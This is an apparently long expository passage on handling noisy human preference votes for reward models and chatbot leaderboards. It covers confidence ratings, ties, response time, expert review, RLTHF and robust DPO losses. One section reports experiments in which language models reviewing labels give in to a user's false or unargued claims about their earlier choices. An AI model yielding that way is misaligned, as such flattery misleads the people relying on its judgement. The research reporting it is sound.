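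Zhao and colleagues suggest using each person's votes to rank the models, then comparing those rankings across people. People who disagree about particular responses tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so someone who clicks at random should produce a ranking unlike anyone else's. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the idea, and it would work only for people who vote often.

Comparing each annotator with the majority would penalize a careful annotator who prefers short answers. A fairer test would split each annotator's votes into two halves and check whether both halves rank the models similarly. Her two rankings would be similar because she keeps favoring the same concise models, but those of someone clicking at random would not.

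This test can't distinguish annotators who read both answers and prefer the longer one from annotators who pick the longer one without reading, since both produce a stable ranking. Gold questions in which the longer response contains an obvious falsehood can help, because a careful reader who usually likes detail should reject that response, while someone who looks only at length will choose it.

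## Recording confidence, strength of preference and ties

Voters often know which of their votes are doubtful, while a filter can only estimate this. Someone who could barely choose and someone who found one response useless press the same button and leave the same record. Leaderboards recover some of this information because votes split when two models are closely matched. Training data usually contain only one vote on each pair of responses, so a close choice looks the same as an obvious one.

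Knowing the strength of a preference can also make a comparison unnecessary. In an example from *ResponseRank*, someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B should also prefer B to C.

### Confidence and strength

Confidence is how sure a person is that one answer is better than another, and strength of preference is how much better they think it is. If two answers differ only by one spelling mistake, nearly everyone is sure that the correct one is better but thinks the difference is slight. If two answers recommend very different doses of a medicine, one may be far better, but a person without medical training may not know which.

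The Bradley–Terry model uses the gap between two answers' scores to represent both how consistently people choose one answer and how much better they think it is. If 99 of 100 people choose a correctly spelled answer over one with a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is 4.6, the same as if 99 of 100 had chosen it over nonsense. Strength ratings could reveal the difference, but confidence ratings could not, because people would be sure of their choice in both cases.

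Someone who calls a tie has compared the responses and found them equal, unlike someone who answers "cannot judge", who has reached no verdict.

### Adding confidence to the fit

Suppose a voter states a probability $c$ that A is better. If $d$ is the score gap between A and B, the loss for her vote is

$$-c\log\sigma(d) - (1-c)\log\sigma(-d)$$

When $c$ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. Otherwise the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = c$, so an answer of 60% pulls the gap towards 0.41 and an answer of 90% pulls it towards 2.20. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026) ranks models with this loss, but takes its probabilities from a proxy for human judgement rather than from voters.

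Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 votes and every voter is certain. The gap is then 2.20, and each vote for B has a residual of −0.9. If one of the voters who chose B were only 60% sure, her vote would count as 0.4 of a win for A. Its residual would be 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so it would pull the gap down a little over half as hard. If all ten were only 60% sure, A's total would be 94 and the gap would be 2.75.

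This loss also lets a hesitant vote for the favorite count against it. A 60% vote for A has a residual of −0.3, so it lowers A's score. That makes sense if the voter is estimating how people in general would split. But if she is describing doubt about her own choice, the loss counts the doubt twice, because uncertain people already split their votes. If all 100 voters had been 75% sure of their choices, A's share would have fallen from 90% to 70% and the gap from 2.20 to 0.85, the same as with a flip rate of 25%. The form should therefore ask how many careful readers out of 100 would prefer A.

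Huang and colleagues suggest that platforms record voters' confidence, but they didn't test this. They note that Arena's fit could use the ratings as weights, so that a hesitant vote counts as less than a full win. If a vote cast with 60% confidence had a weight of 0.2, the ten hesitant upsets would count as two votes, and the gap would be $\ln(90/2)$, or 3.81. If everyone were equally hesitant, the weights would cancel out and the gap would stay at 2.20.

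Weighting votes by strength of preference also changes what a leaderboard measures. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer model A and 40 strongly prefer model B. If slight preferences have a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, B leads by 120 to 60, although most people preferred A and nobody made a mistake.

### Grades, margins and thresholds

Most forms ask for a grade, such as "slightly better", instead of a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three ways in which developers have used grades to train reward models:

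- Meta tried requiring a margin for Llama 2. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d - m)$, where $m$ runs from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". At a gap of 2.2, a margin of 3 raises the loss from about 0.1 to 1.2, so training keeps widening the gap.
- Nvidia multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 for HelpSteer2, so a strong preference counted for three times as much as a slight one.
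- Other developers gave each grade a fixed probability, such as 65% for the weakest and 95% for the strongest, and used the loss for stated probabilities. These values aim for gaps of 0.62 and 2.94.

Developers have to choose all these numbers by hand, but Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data with an ordinal model. Its thresholds divide the possible score gaps into one interval per grade. At a score gap of $d$, the chance of a grade at or below level $k$ is $\sigma(\zeta_k - d)$, where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold above that level. Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. At a gap of 1, the model assigns a probability of 27% to "A much better", 35% to "A slightly better", 20% to a tie, and 18% to the two grades for B combined.

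If annotators rarely choose "much better", the outer thresholds move outwards, and "much better" comes to mean a larger gap. The fit also needs a penalty on large thresholds. Otherwise, once every training pair falls in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss. Ordinal models of paired comparisons are much older than reward models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a 1986 paper by Gerhard Tutz on Bradley–Terry models with ordered responses.

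Afsharrad and colleagues compared these methods on data without added noise. They trained three language models on each of two HelpSteer datasets and tested every resulting reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which makes 12 tests per method. Averaging their published scores gives:

| Use of the grades | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, the same on both sides | 71.1% |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 69.4% |
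| Required margin | 69.1% |
| Learned thresholds with a loss that penalises every violated threshold | 68.0% |
| Learned thresholds, separate on each side | 67.6% |
| Fixed probabilities | 66.8% |

The best version beat all three older methods in only 7 of the 12 tests, and the other two versions with learned thresholds did worse on average than margins or multiplied losses. Learning the thresholds therefore does not reliably improve results by itself.

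These tests compare ways of using grades with one another. In one setting, Afsharrad and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which uses only bare choices. The best ordinal version made 35% fewer errors than this model on RewardBench (282 against 433), but the ordinal version also had its largest lead over the older methods in this setting. The average margin of its errors was smaller too, at 0.50 against 3.83. Part of that difference may come from the penalty on large thresholds, which also holds down the scale of the rewards.

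The grades are hard to predict. On 448 held-out comparisons, the best version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time.

### Trials with people

In support of confidence ratings, Huang and colleagues cite a study of sound recordings. Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, asked 300 Mechanical Turk workers whether they could hear a jackhammer in ten-second clips of city noise. Each worker judged 20 clips, mixed to be confusing, and earned a bonus that depended on performance. The researchers assigned workers at random to one of three forms:

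- One form asked only for a yes or no.
- Another also asked for confidence, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.
- A betting form repeatedly offered a choice between a lottery and a prize for being right. The lottery's chance of winning rose from 50% to 90%, and the point at which the worker switched to the lottery revealed her confidence.

The yes-or-no answers were significantly more accurate on both forms that measured confidence. The comparison ignored the confidence ratings, so weighting the answers by them can't explain the improvement. Workers could change their answers during the extra step on these forms, and the improvement may have come from this second look. Méndez Méndez and colleagues favor that explanation but didn't record whether workers replayed clips or changed their answers.

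Averaging several workers' stated probabilities for each clip gave more accurate results than averaging their yes-or-no answers. The researchers estimated that measuring confidence improved the yes-or-no answers as much as adding a second worker per clip would have. But every clip had a correct answer, and the workers knew that their pay depended on it. The result may not carry over to preference votes, such as a choice between two AI-written poems, which have no correct answer.

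*Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere on one of its language models, describes a more modest benefit. Annotators score each of two responses from 1 to 5, then compare them on a five-point scale that includes a tie. A typical evaluation uses 800 prompts and about 65 annotators. Cohere found that the five-point scale helped annotators gain confidence in their ratings, but using all five points to calculate win rates didn't change the ranking of models. That is plausible when each model has hundreds of votes, because the win rate already reflects how clearly one model is better.

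Reward models could benefit more from graded preferences, since they usually get only one vote per pair. *ResponseRank* tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of AI responses and marked their preference as slight or clear. Its method sorts each annotator's votes by strength and trains the reward model to score the two responses further apart when that annotator's preference was stronger. Over 30 training runs, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for reward models, by an average of 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

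Ranking the pairs by agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. With this signal, the reward model matched the ordinary method using about 30% fewer pairs. This saves money only for a company that already pays for several votes per pair, because collecting four votes instead of one costs far more than using 30% fewer pairs saves.

### Ties and "cannot judge"

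Some forms don't allow ties. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated videos, required annotators to pick a winner and rate it slightly, clearly or much better. Forcing a choice works if people have at least a faint preference, but when they have none, as with the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, their choices are random.

A tie button only partly solves this problem. Suppose 20 of 100 people can't judge a pair and 90% of the other 80 prefer A:

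- If the 20 guess, A gets about 82 votes and the fitted gap is 1.52.
- If they press "tie" and the fit counts each tie as half a win for both sides, A still gets 82 and the gap is still 1.52. The tie button has removed the luck of the guesses but not the shrinkage.
- If they press "cannot judge" and the analyst leaves them out, A gets 72 votes out of 80 and the gap is 2.20.

Real ties should be kept because they are evidence that the gap between two responses is small. A form therefore needs separate buttons for ties and for pairs that the annotator can't judge. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, gave annotators three options besides picking a winner: "both good", "both bad" and "incomprehensible prompt". It told them to use ties sparingly. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a tie button but combines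 "both bad" with "cannot judge", so its labels can't separate two useless answers from a pair that the annotator couldn't assess.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether ties on Arena mean that two models are equally good. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in their three datasets were ties. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current scores and then updating the scores. Skipping the update after a tie raised prediction accuracy, in relative terms, by about 1% for Bradley–Terry scores and 3% for Elo. On one dataset, accuracy with Bradley–Terry rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not improve accuracy.

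Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If both models name the capital of France correctly, a tie is weak evidence about which is better at harder tasks.

They also found that models with similar scores tied hardly more often than models further apart. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinal model would predict a similar pattern. If its tie threshold is set to produce 35% ties between models with equal scores, it predicts 33% at a score gap of 0.5 and 28% at a gap of 1. The effect of the prompt is more convincing, and a fit could account for it by letting the tie threshold vary with the prompt's difficulty.

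### Response time

A site can also estimate strength of preference by timing the vote instead of asking. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) argues for this measure because it takes no effort from the voter. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option by a set amount. This happens faster when one option is much better than when the two are close.

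Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. If $r$ is the difference in reward between A and B and $a$ is the amount of evidence the person requires, then

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of $2ar$. With $a = 1$, the model predicts:

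| Score gap | Votes for A | Average decision time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.73 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 0.39 |

Decision time is most useful when preferences are clear. As the gap grows from 2.2 to 5.0, the vote share rises by only nine percentage points, but the decision time falls by almost half. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in the features of the responses, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method avoids this growth.

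The method was tested only on simulated response times, including times for about 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. The tests show that it works if people behave as the model assumes. Real voters' response times also include reading time, which the model needs an estimate of. For long answers, reading may take so much longer than deciding that the signal is lost.

In simulations, *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as much data when it used response times. Its results with real response times were weak, perhaps partly because of the annotation form. The MultiPref annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge separate qualities and explain their choices, which could obscure how long they spent deciding.

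Even perfectly measured response times would not show which votes went to the worse option. In this version of the model, people take as long on average to choose the worse option as the better one, so response time indicates only how close the two options are. Treating speed as strength of preference would also make people who vote without reading appear to have very strong preferences.

### Which mistakes a rating can catch

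Ratings of preference strength work best when a person is honestly unsure. If she finds two responses close, she can mark a slight preference, which reduces the effect of a choice she might not make again tomorrow. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences repeated less often than strong ones, so the paper tested its models only on pairs rated "much better".

A mis-click is harder to catch. Someone who strongly prefers A but presses B may then rate her preference as strong, since she is thinking of A. If the training loss triples the weight of strong preferences, her mistake counts three times as much. A single scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" gives more protection. On a scale of eight buttons without a midpoint, hitting the neighboring button changes the winner only if the voter was aiming for one of the two middle buttons. Otherwise it changes the grade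 by one step, an error that did little harm in Afsharrad and colleagues' noise tests.

For inattentive voters, everything depends on how they fill in the rating. Suppose 20% of votes are coin flips and 90% of the careful votes go to A. Ratings count as weights from 1 to 3, and the careful votes have an average weight of 2 whichever side they favor:

| How inattentive voters rate their votes | A's weighted share | Fitted gap |
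|---|---|---|
| Always lowest | 85.6% | 1.78 |
| At random | 82.0% | 1.52 |
| Always highest | 79.1% | 1.33 |

The true gap is 2.20, and the fitted gap without ratings would be 1.52. Random ratings don't help, and a voter who always clicks the top grade does more damage than they would without ratings. Ratings also don't correct for shortcuts that people trust, because someone who takes length as a sign of quality can be sincerely confident in the longer answer.

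### Calibration, scales and effort

People are well calibrated if they are right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Méndez Méndez and colleagues cite research showing that people often misjudge their own confidence, and that two people with equally clear impressions can use different standards for calling themselves confident.

Annotators differ just as much in how they use verbal grades. In *WorldJen*, one annotator called the winner "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons and another did so in 62.6%. If "slightly", "clearly" and "much" counted as 1, 2 and 3, the second annotator's votes would have 43% more weight on average. *WorldJen* avoids this in its human ranking by using only the direction of each vote.

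Tie buttons have the same problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators called ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But an annotator who calls more ties also casts fewer decisive votes, so her ranking is noisier even if every tie is sincere.

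An analyst can standardise each person's ratings, so that a grade counts as strong only if it is strong relative to that person's other grades. Méndez Méndez and colleagues tried this and found no significant improvement in individual workers' ratings. Standardising can also remove real information when one person happens to receive more one-sided pairs than another.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* avoids scales by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The gap in the weaker preference becomes the minimum margin for the stronger one. In tests with preferences derived from AI scores, one version of the method ranked held-out pairs about eight percentage points more accurately than the best alternative. When a language model made the comparisons instead, only the quality of the generated text improved. People might find the task tiring because they would have to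 keep two prompts and four responses in mind.

Any extra question takes time. In the jackhammer study, the median time for 20 clips rose from 6.5 minutes to 7.7 with the confidence question and 7.2 with the betting form. These figures are rough, because the researchers timed only 20 people on each of the longer forms, and the mean times didn't rise. If a rating makes each vote 10% more expensive, the same budget buys about 9% fewer votes. For close comparisons, the rating is worth the lost votes if it lowers the flip rate from 10% to about 8%. Unpaid visitors may leave if the question annoys them.

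A company can also use confidence ratings without using them to fit the model. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three annotators compared each pair of research reports and could mark their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers used these ratings only to send low-confidence pairs back for new votes. Poor calibration then mainly affects how much relabeling the company pays for, although a mis-click marked as high confidence still goes unchecked.

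## Having people or models review votes

A voter who is sure of a wrong choice won't report any doubt, so someone else has to catch the mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaderboards use mediators to make "fine-grained assessments of crowdsourced responses". They credit the idea to *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Shachar Don-Yehiya and 19 colleagues. They also cite it for the related idea of sending prompts that need special knowledge to people who have it. Their own proposal is one sentence long and untested, so most of the details are undecided.

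### What a mediator would do

On a site like Arena, a mediator would see the prompt and both responses, with the models' names hidden, and could confirm, reverse or discard the vote. She could look up a fact or run code, but she couldn't know what the voter wanted, because she didn't write the prompt. For example, she could establish that a round cake pan is smaller than a rectangular one, but not whether a student asking for C++ projects wanted something involving AI. A cautious rule would let her reverse a vote only when it conflicts with something she can check.

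The mediator should also judge the pair before she sees how the visitor voted. Suppose 15% of votes are wrong, and the mediator always finds the right answer when she looks for it, but 40% of the time she accepts the recorded vote without checking. Then 6% of all votes stay wrong, and the platform now treats them as correct. This risk is real, since participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment let 91% of swapped choices pass, although they believed those choices were their own.

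Careful review is slow. The experts who rejudged early Arena votes for Chiang and colleagues took three to five minutes per comparison. At four minutes each, reviewing the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text leaderboard would take about 616,000 hours, or a year's work for 300 people.

A quick second look at preference labels may do little to improve a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people check labels in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of checked labels. When the reviewers saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, it rose to 72.1. When they also had search engines, AI assistants and a strict set of rules, it rose to 74.2. Each method used different pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score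 by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the quick second look may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues argue in their study of Arena's early log that people have become pickier about chatbots. A mediator reviewing a 2023 vote today might therefore call both answers bad, even though the visitor who cast it was pleased with one of them. Asking the mediator only which answer is better avoids most of this problem.

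### Expert audits of public leaderboards

It is unclear whether any public leaderboard has had mediators correct its votes. The closest documented cases are one-off audits in which experts rejudge a sample of comparisons.

Chiang and colleagues gave graduate students, serving as experts, 160 comparisons without showing them the visitors' votes. Visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13b 81.2% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. Visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo 76.3% of the time, and the experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. The experts favored the same model in both pairings, but by wider margins, as expected if some visitors had voted carelessly. If the experts were always right and the visitors' mistakes were random, these figures would imply a flip rate between 8% and 17%.

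*VisionArena* (2024) describes a similar audit of votes on questions about images. Scores based on 516 expert judgements correlated closely with the public scores (0.88). Excluding ties, visitors agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. An expert mediator who overruled every decisive vote she disagreed with would therefore change 28 in 100, but another expert would dispute 23 in 100 of her own choices, so many of her changes would replace one defensible opinion with another.

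Both teams used the experts to assess the leaderboard, not to correct it. Other platforms focus on choosing voters. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, collected its first 20,832 votes from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers.

Experts still disagree with each other. On *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare AI-generated research ideas, pairwise agreement on overall quality was only 56.8%. The ranking was much steadier than the individual votes. When the researchers recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, its average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.98.

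### Second opinions or new comparisons?

If three people judge a comparison and each is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$$

The first term covers two wrong answers and the second covers three. Majority voting reduces a 15% error rate to 6.1%, but a 30% error rate only to 21.6%. A platform can get the same result with fewer judgements by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. That takes an average of 2.26 judgements per comparison at a 15% error rate and 2.42 at 30%.

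The same effort could instead buy votes on new comparisons. For two closely matched models, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so it is possible to compare the two policies. The last three columns show how many judgements each policy needs for every one that error-free voters would need:

| Error rate of one person | Error rate of a majority of three | One vote per comparison | Third vote only after a disagreement | Three votes on every comparison |
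|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.1% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

New comparisons win in both rows. They also bring in new prompts, which second opinions don't.

Review is more worthwhile when a mediator does it, because she is more accurate than an ordinary voter. If she made no mistakes and reviewed every vote, each review would help about as much as one new vote when voters err 15% of the time, and about as much as five when they err 30% of the time. Each review takes three to five minutes, so paying her to check every vote makes sense only when voters are very unreliable or new votes are expensive. But collecting new votes from the same public does not correct the shrinkage of score gaps, and those votes will reflect any shortcut that voters share.

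Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. Suppose one comparison in ten contains a confident falsehood that fools everyone, and people err independently on 5.6% of the rest. Each person is again wrong 15% of the time, but a majority of three is still wrong 10.8% of the time, and adding more people can't bring that below 10%. When most people, but not all, make the same mistake, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single person. If 60% prefer a false answer because it is longer, a majority of three prefers it 65% of the time. A mediator helps with such pairs only if she does something the voters didn't, such as looking up the fact.

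Recording only the majority's choice also distorts the scores when people honestly differ. If 90% of careful people prefer A to B, a majority of three prefers A 97.2% of the time, and the gap between their fitted scores grows from 2.20 to 3.55. Leaderboard operators can avoid this by entering all three judgements as separate votes.

### Which votes to review

Reviewing randomly chosen votes finds few mistakes, but it is the only simple way to learn how common they are. Reviewing 1,000 of them would take about 67 hours and, if 15% of all votes are wrong, would give the error rate to within about two percentage points. Surge AI didn't explain how it chose the 500 Arena votes it reviewed, so its 52% disagreement rate can't be applied to the whole leaderboard.

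A platform that wants to correct mistakes can review the pairs on which judges disagree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, language models voted three times on each pair, and four people then judged 100 of the pairs. When the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label 77.4% of the time if the models had been unanimous and 57.9% if they had split two to one. Reviewing split labels would therefore uncover nearly twice as many errors per hour as reviewing unanimous ones. The percentages probably come from 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the difference could be due to chance. People also agreed less with one another on the split pairs, so a reviewer would spend more time on questions without a clear answer.

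Reviewers can also check votes that contradict a reward model. Like automatic filters, this flags votes from people with unusual tastes as well as from careless people, but a reviewer can keep a sincere vote.

Selecting votes by their influence on the ranking leaves the fewest to review. Huang and colleagues found two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, which a mediator could review in about ten minutes. But the same model lost both, so any correction could only help that model.

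Reviewing only one model's losses can inflate its score. In the earlier example, A won 700 of its 1,000 votes against C, and B won 701. Suppose 10% of votes are flipped and careful voters would prefer A to C 75% of the time. On average, 75 of A's 300 losses and 25 of its 700 wins are then mistakes. If mediators review all of A's losses and nothing else, A rises to 775 wins. That is far more than B has, although B may be just as good, and more than the 750 A would have without any mistakes. A company could get this result for its own model by reporting suspicious losses.

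Reviewing equal numbers of wins and losses would be wasteful, because mistakes are much more common among the losses. The platform can instead set separate review rates for wins and losses in advance, use the same two rates for every model, and scale up the mistakes it finds. Suppose it reviews one in five of A's losses and one in twenty of its wins. It can expect to find 15 mistaken losses, each counting five times, and 1.25 mistaken wins, each counting twenty times. The estimated correction is 75 − 25, or 50 extra wins, which gives the right total of 750 after 95 reviews. The estimate is noisy, since finding one more mistaken win would lower it by 20.

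### RLTHF

The most detailed test of directing human effort comes from training data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started with labels from a language model, GPT-4o, and used people to correct them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. They flip the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the pairs that come next in the order.
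4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the GPT-4o labels that look safest. Then they sort the pairs again.

The researchers ran several rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label all the data. On HH-RLHF, people labeled 6% of the full dataset, or about 24% of that quarter, and accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, people labeled 7%, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

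Xu and colleagues also trained language models with DPO on each set of labels. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged how often they beat their starting version:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. A few corrections have little effect on a reward model if thousands of uncorrected labels outweigh them. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF, five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%. Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful GPT-4o labels, raised it only to 75.8%. With all the steps, accuracy reached 87.7%.

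These results support targeting more than they support mediators. The human labels corrected a language model's labels rather than other people's votes, and they came from the same datasets as the fully human comparison, so nobody gave the difficult pairs extra care. The accuracy on HH-RLHF is also surprisingly high. Wu's reward models got only about two thirds of pairs right on that dataset, which suggests that RLTHF's test pairs were easier or had cleaner labels.

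### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review millions of votes cheaply. But in the Skywork experiments, filtering the labels with language models and no human guidance raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, while human review raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already checked raised the score 0.9 points above unguided filtering. Liu and colleagues therefore had people check a small set of labels and language models extend those judgements to millions more.

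In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check human labels for emotions and moral values in short texts. Such labels are as open to interpretation as preferences. They put a text and its human label among the examples in the prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. Because the model could copy the answer, it gave a different label only when the human one seemed very unlikely. It accepted labels from different annotators at similar rates, even when those annotators often disagreed with one another.

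Six of the researchers' colleagues reviewed labels that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had rejected. They tended to agree that the labels were unreasonable and to prefer the models' alternatives. Correcting the labels raised a small classifier's score only slightly, from 0.652 to 0.653 on one dataset and from 0.689 to 0.692 on another. Replacing all the human labels with a language model's predictions lowered the scores to 0.427 and 0.613.

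Asking the same model several times is a poor substitute for asking several people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 answers three times each. One gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average human score. Both models were old and the answers came from a very weak model, so stronger reviewers should agree with people more often. Even then, a majority vote can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time.

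Language models can also give inconsistent answers when the form of the question changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model's estimates are $300 for one flight and $250 for another, its answer to a direct question about the difference should be $50. The answers were often inconsistent, and averaging repeated answers didn't fix this. Judging text is a different task, but a platform that asks a model both to score responses singly and to compare them in pairs should check that the results match.

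A reviewer must also resist suggestion. Wu gave fifteen language models 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and asked them to choose one from each pair and explain why. In one condition, the next message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

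In another version, the models gave their choice without reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always objected.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the user correctly recalled the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. Giving in is not always a mistake, since many HH-RLHF pairs are close and the first choice may have been wrong. But the user offered no argument, so the models were not responding to new evidence.

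Wu also reports that models gave way more easily when their preference was weak. The study counted a preference as weak if it went against the original human label, which is a doubtful measure of the model's confidence.

The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and Wu didn't test a model reviewing a stranger's vote, which is the case that matters most here. The results are still a good reason to hide the original vote from AI reviewers as well as human ones.

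Chochlakis and colleagues advise against always accepting the model's correction. They suggest showing a flagged item to the original annotator again. Only the voter knows which button she meant to press, so a public platform could ask her to review a flagged vote right after she casts it, while both responses are still on the screen and the models' names are still hidden.

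## Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Reviewers can check only a small share of the labels in a large training set. For the rest, a developer can change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. The simplest methods assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped.

Let $d$ be the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the recorded loser. The ordinary loss on the recorded label is $L = -\log\sigma(d)$, and the loss on the reversed label is $L' = -\log\sigma(-d) = L + d$. When $d = 2$, $L$ is 0.127 and $L'$ is 2.127.

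### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains on a mixture of the two losses:

$$(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L' = L + \varepsilon d$$

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this version in 2023 as conservative DPO. With ε = 0.1, it treats every label as 90% likely to be correct. The loss is 0.41 at a gap of 1, falls to its minimum of 0.33 at a gap of $\ln 9$ (about 2.2), and rises to 0.42 at a gap of 4. Training therefore increases gaps below 2.2 and reduces gaps above it.

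Limiting the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses is useful because a large network can memorise every label, including the wrong ones, and the ordinary loss keeps falling as that gap grows.

But smoothing adds to the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 10% cuts A's share from 90% to 82% and the gap from 2.20 to 1.52. Smoothing then turns the 82% into 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.1, or 75.6%, and the gap falls to 1.13.

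### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss in the opposite direction. Their robust DPO uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon} = L - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model favors the truly better response by 2. With a correct label, the corrected loss is 0.127 − 0.25 = −0.123. With a flipped label, $L$ is 2.127 and $d$ is −2, so the corrected loss is 2.377. Nine labels in ten are correct, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, which is exactly the loss without any flips. The same holds at every gap, so with enough data the fit recovers the true 90% from the recorded 82%.

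The price is higher variance. The average stays at 0.127, but individual losses spread further apart as ε rises:

| Flip rate | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.12 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| 20% | −0.54 | 2.79 | 1.33 |
| 30% | −1.37 | 3.63 | 2.29 |
| 40% | −3.87 | 6.13 | 4.90 |
| 45% | −8.87 | 11.13 | 9.95 |

At 50%, the formula divides by zero, as it should, because the labels then contain no information.

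Memorisation is also a bigger problem than with smoothing. If each pair has one label and the network can fit every label, the corrected loss has no minimum. At ε = 0.1, the loss keeps falling by at least 0.125 for each unit added to the gap, whether the label is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proof by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer might have to stop training early.

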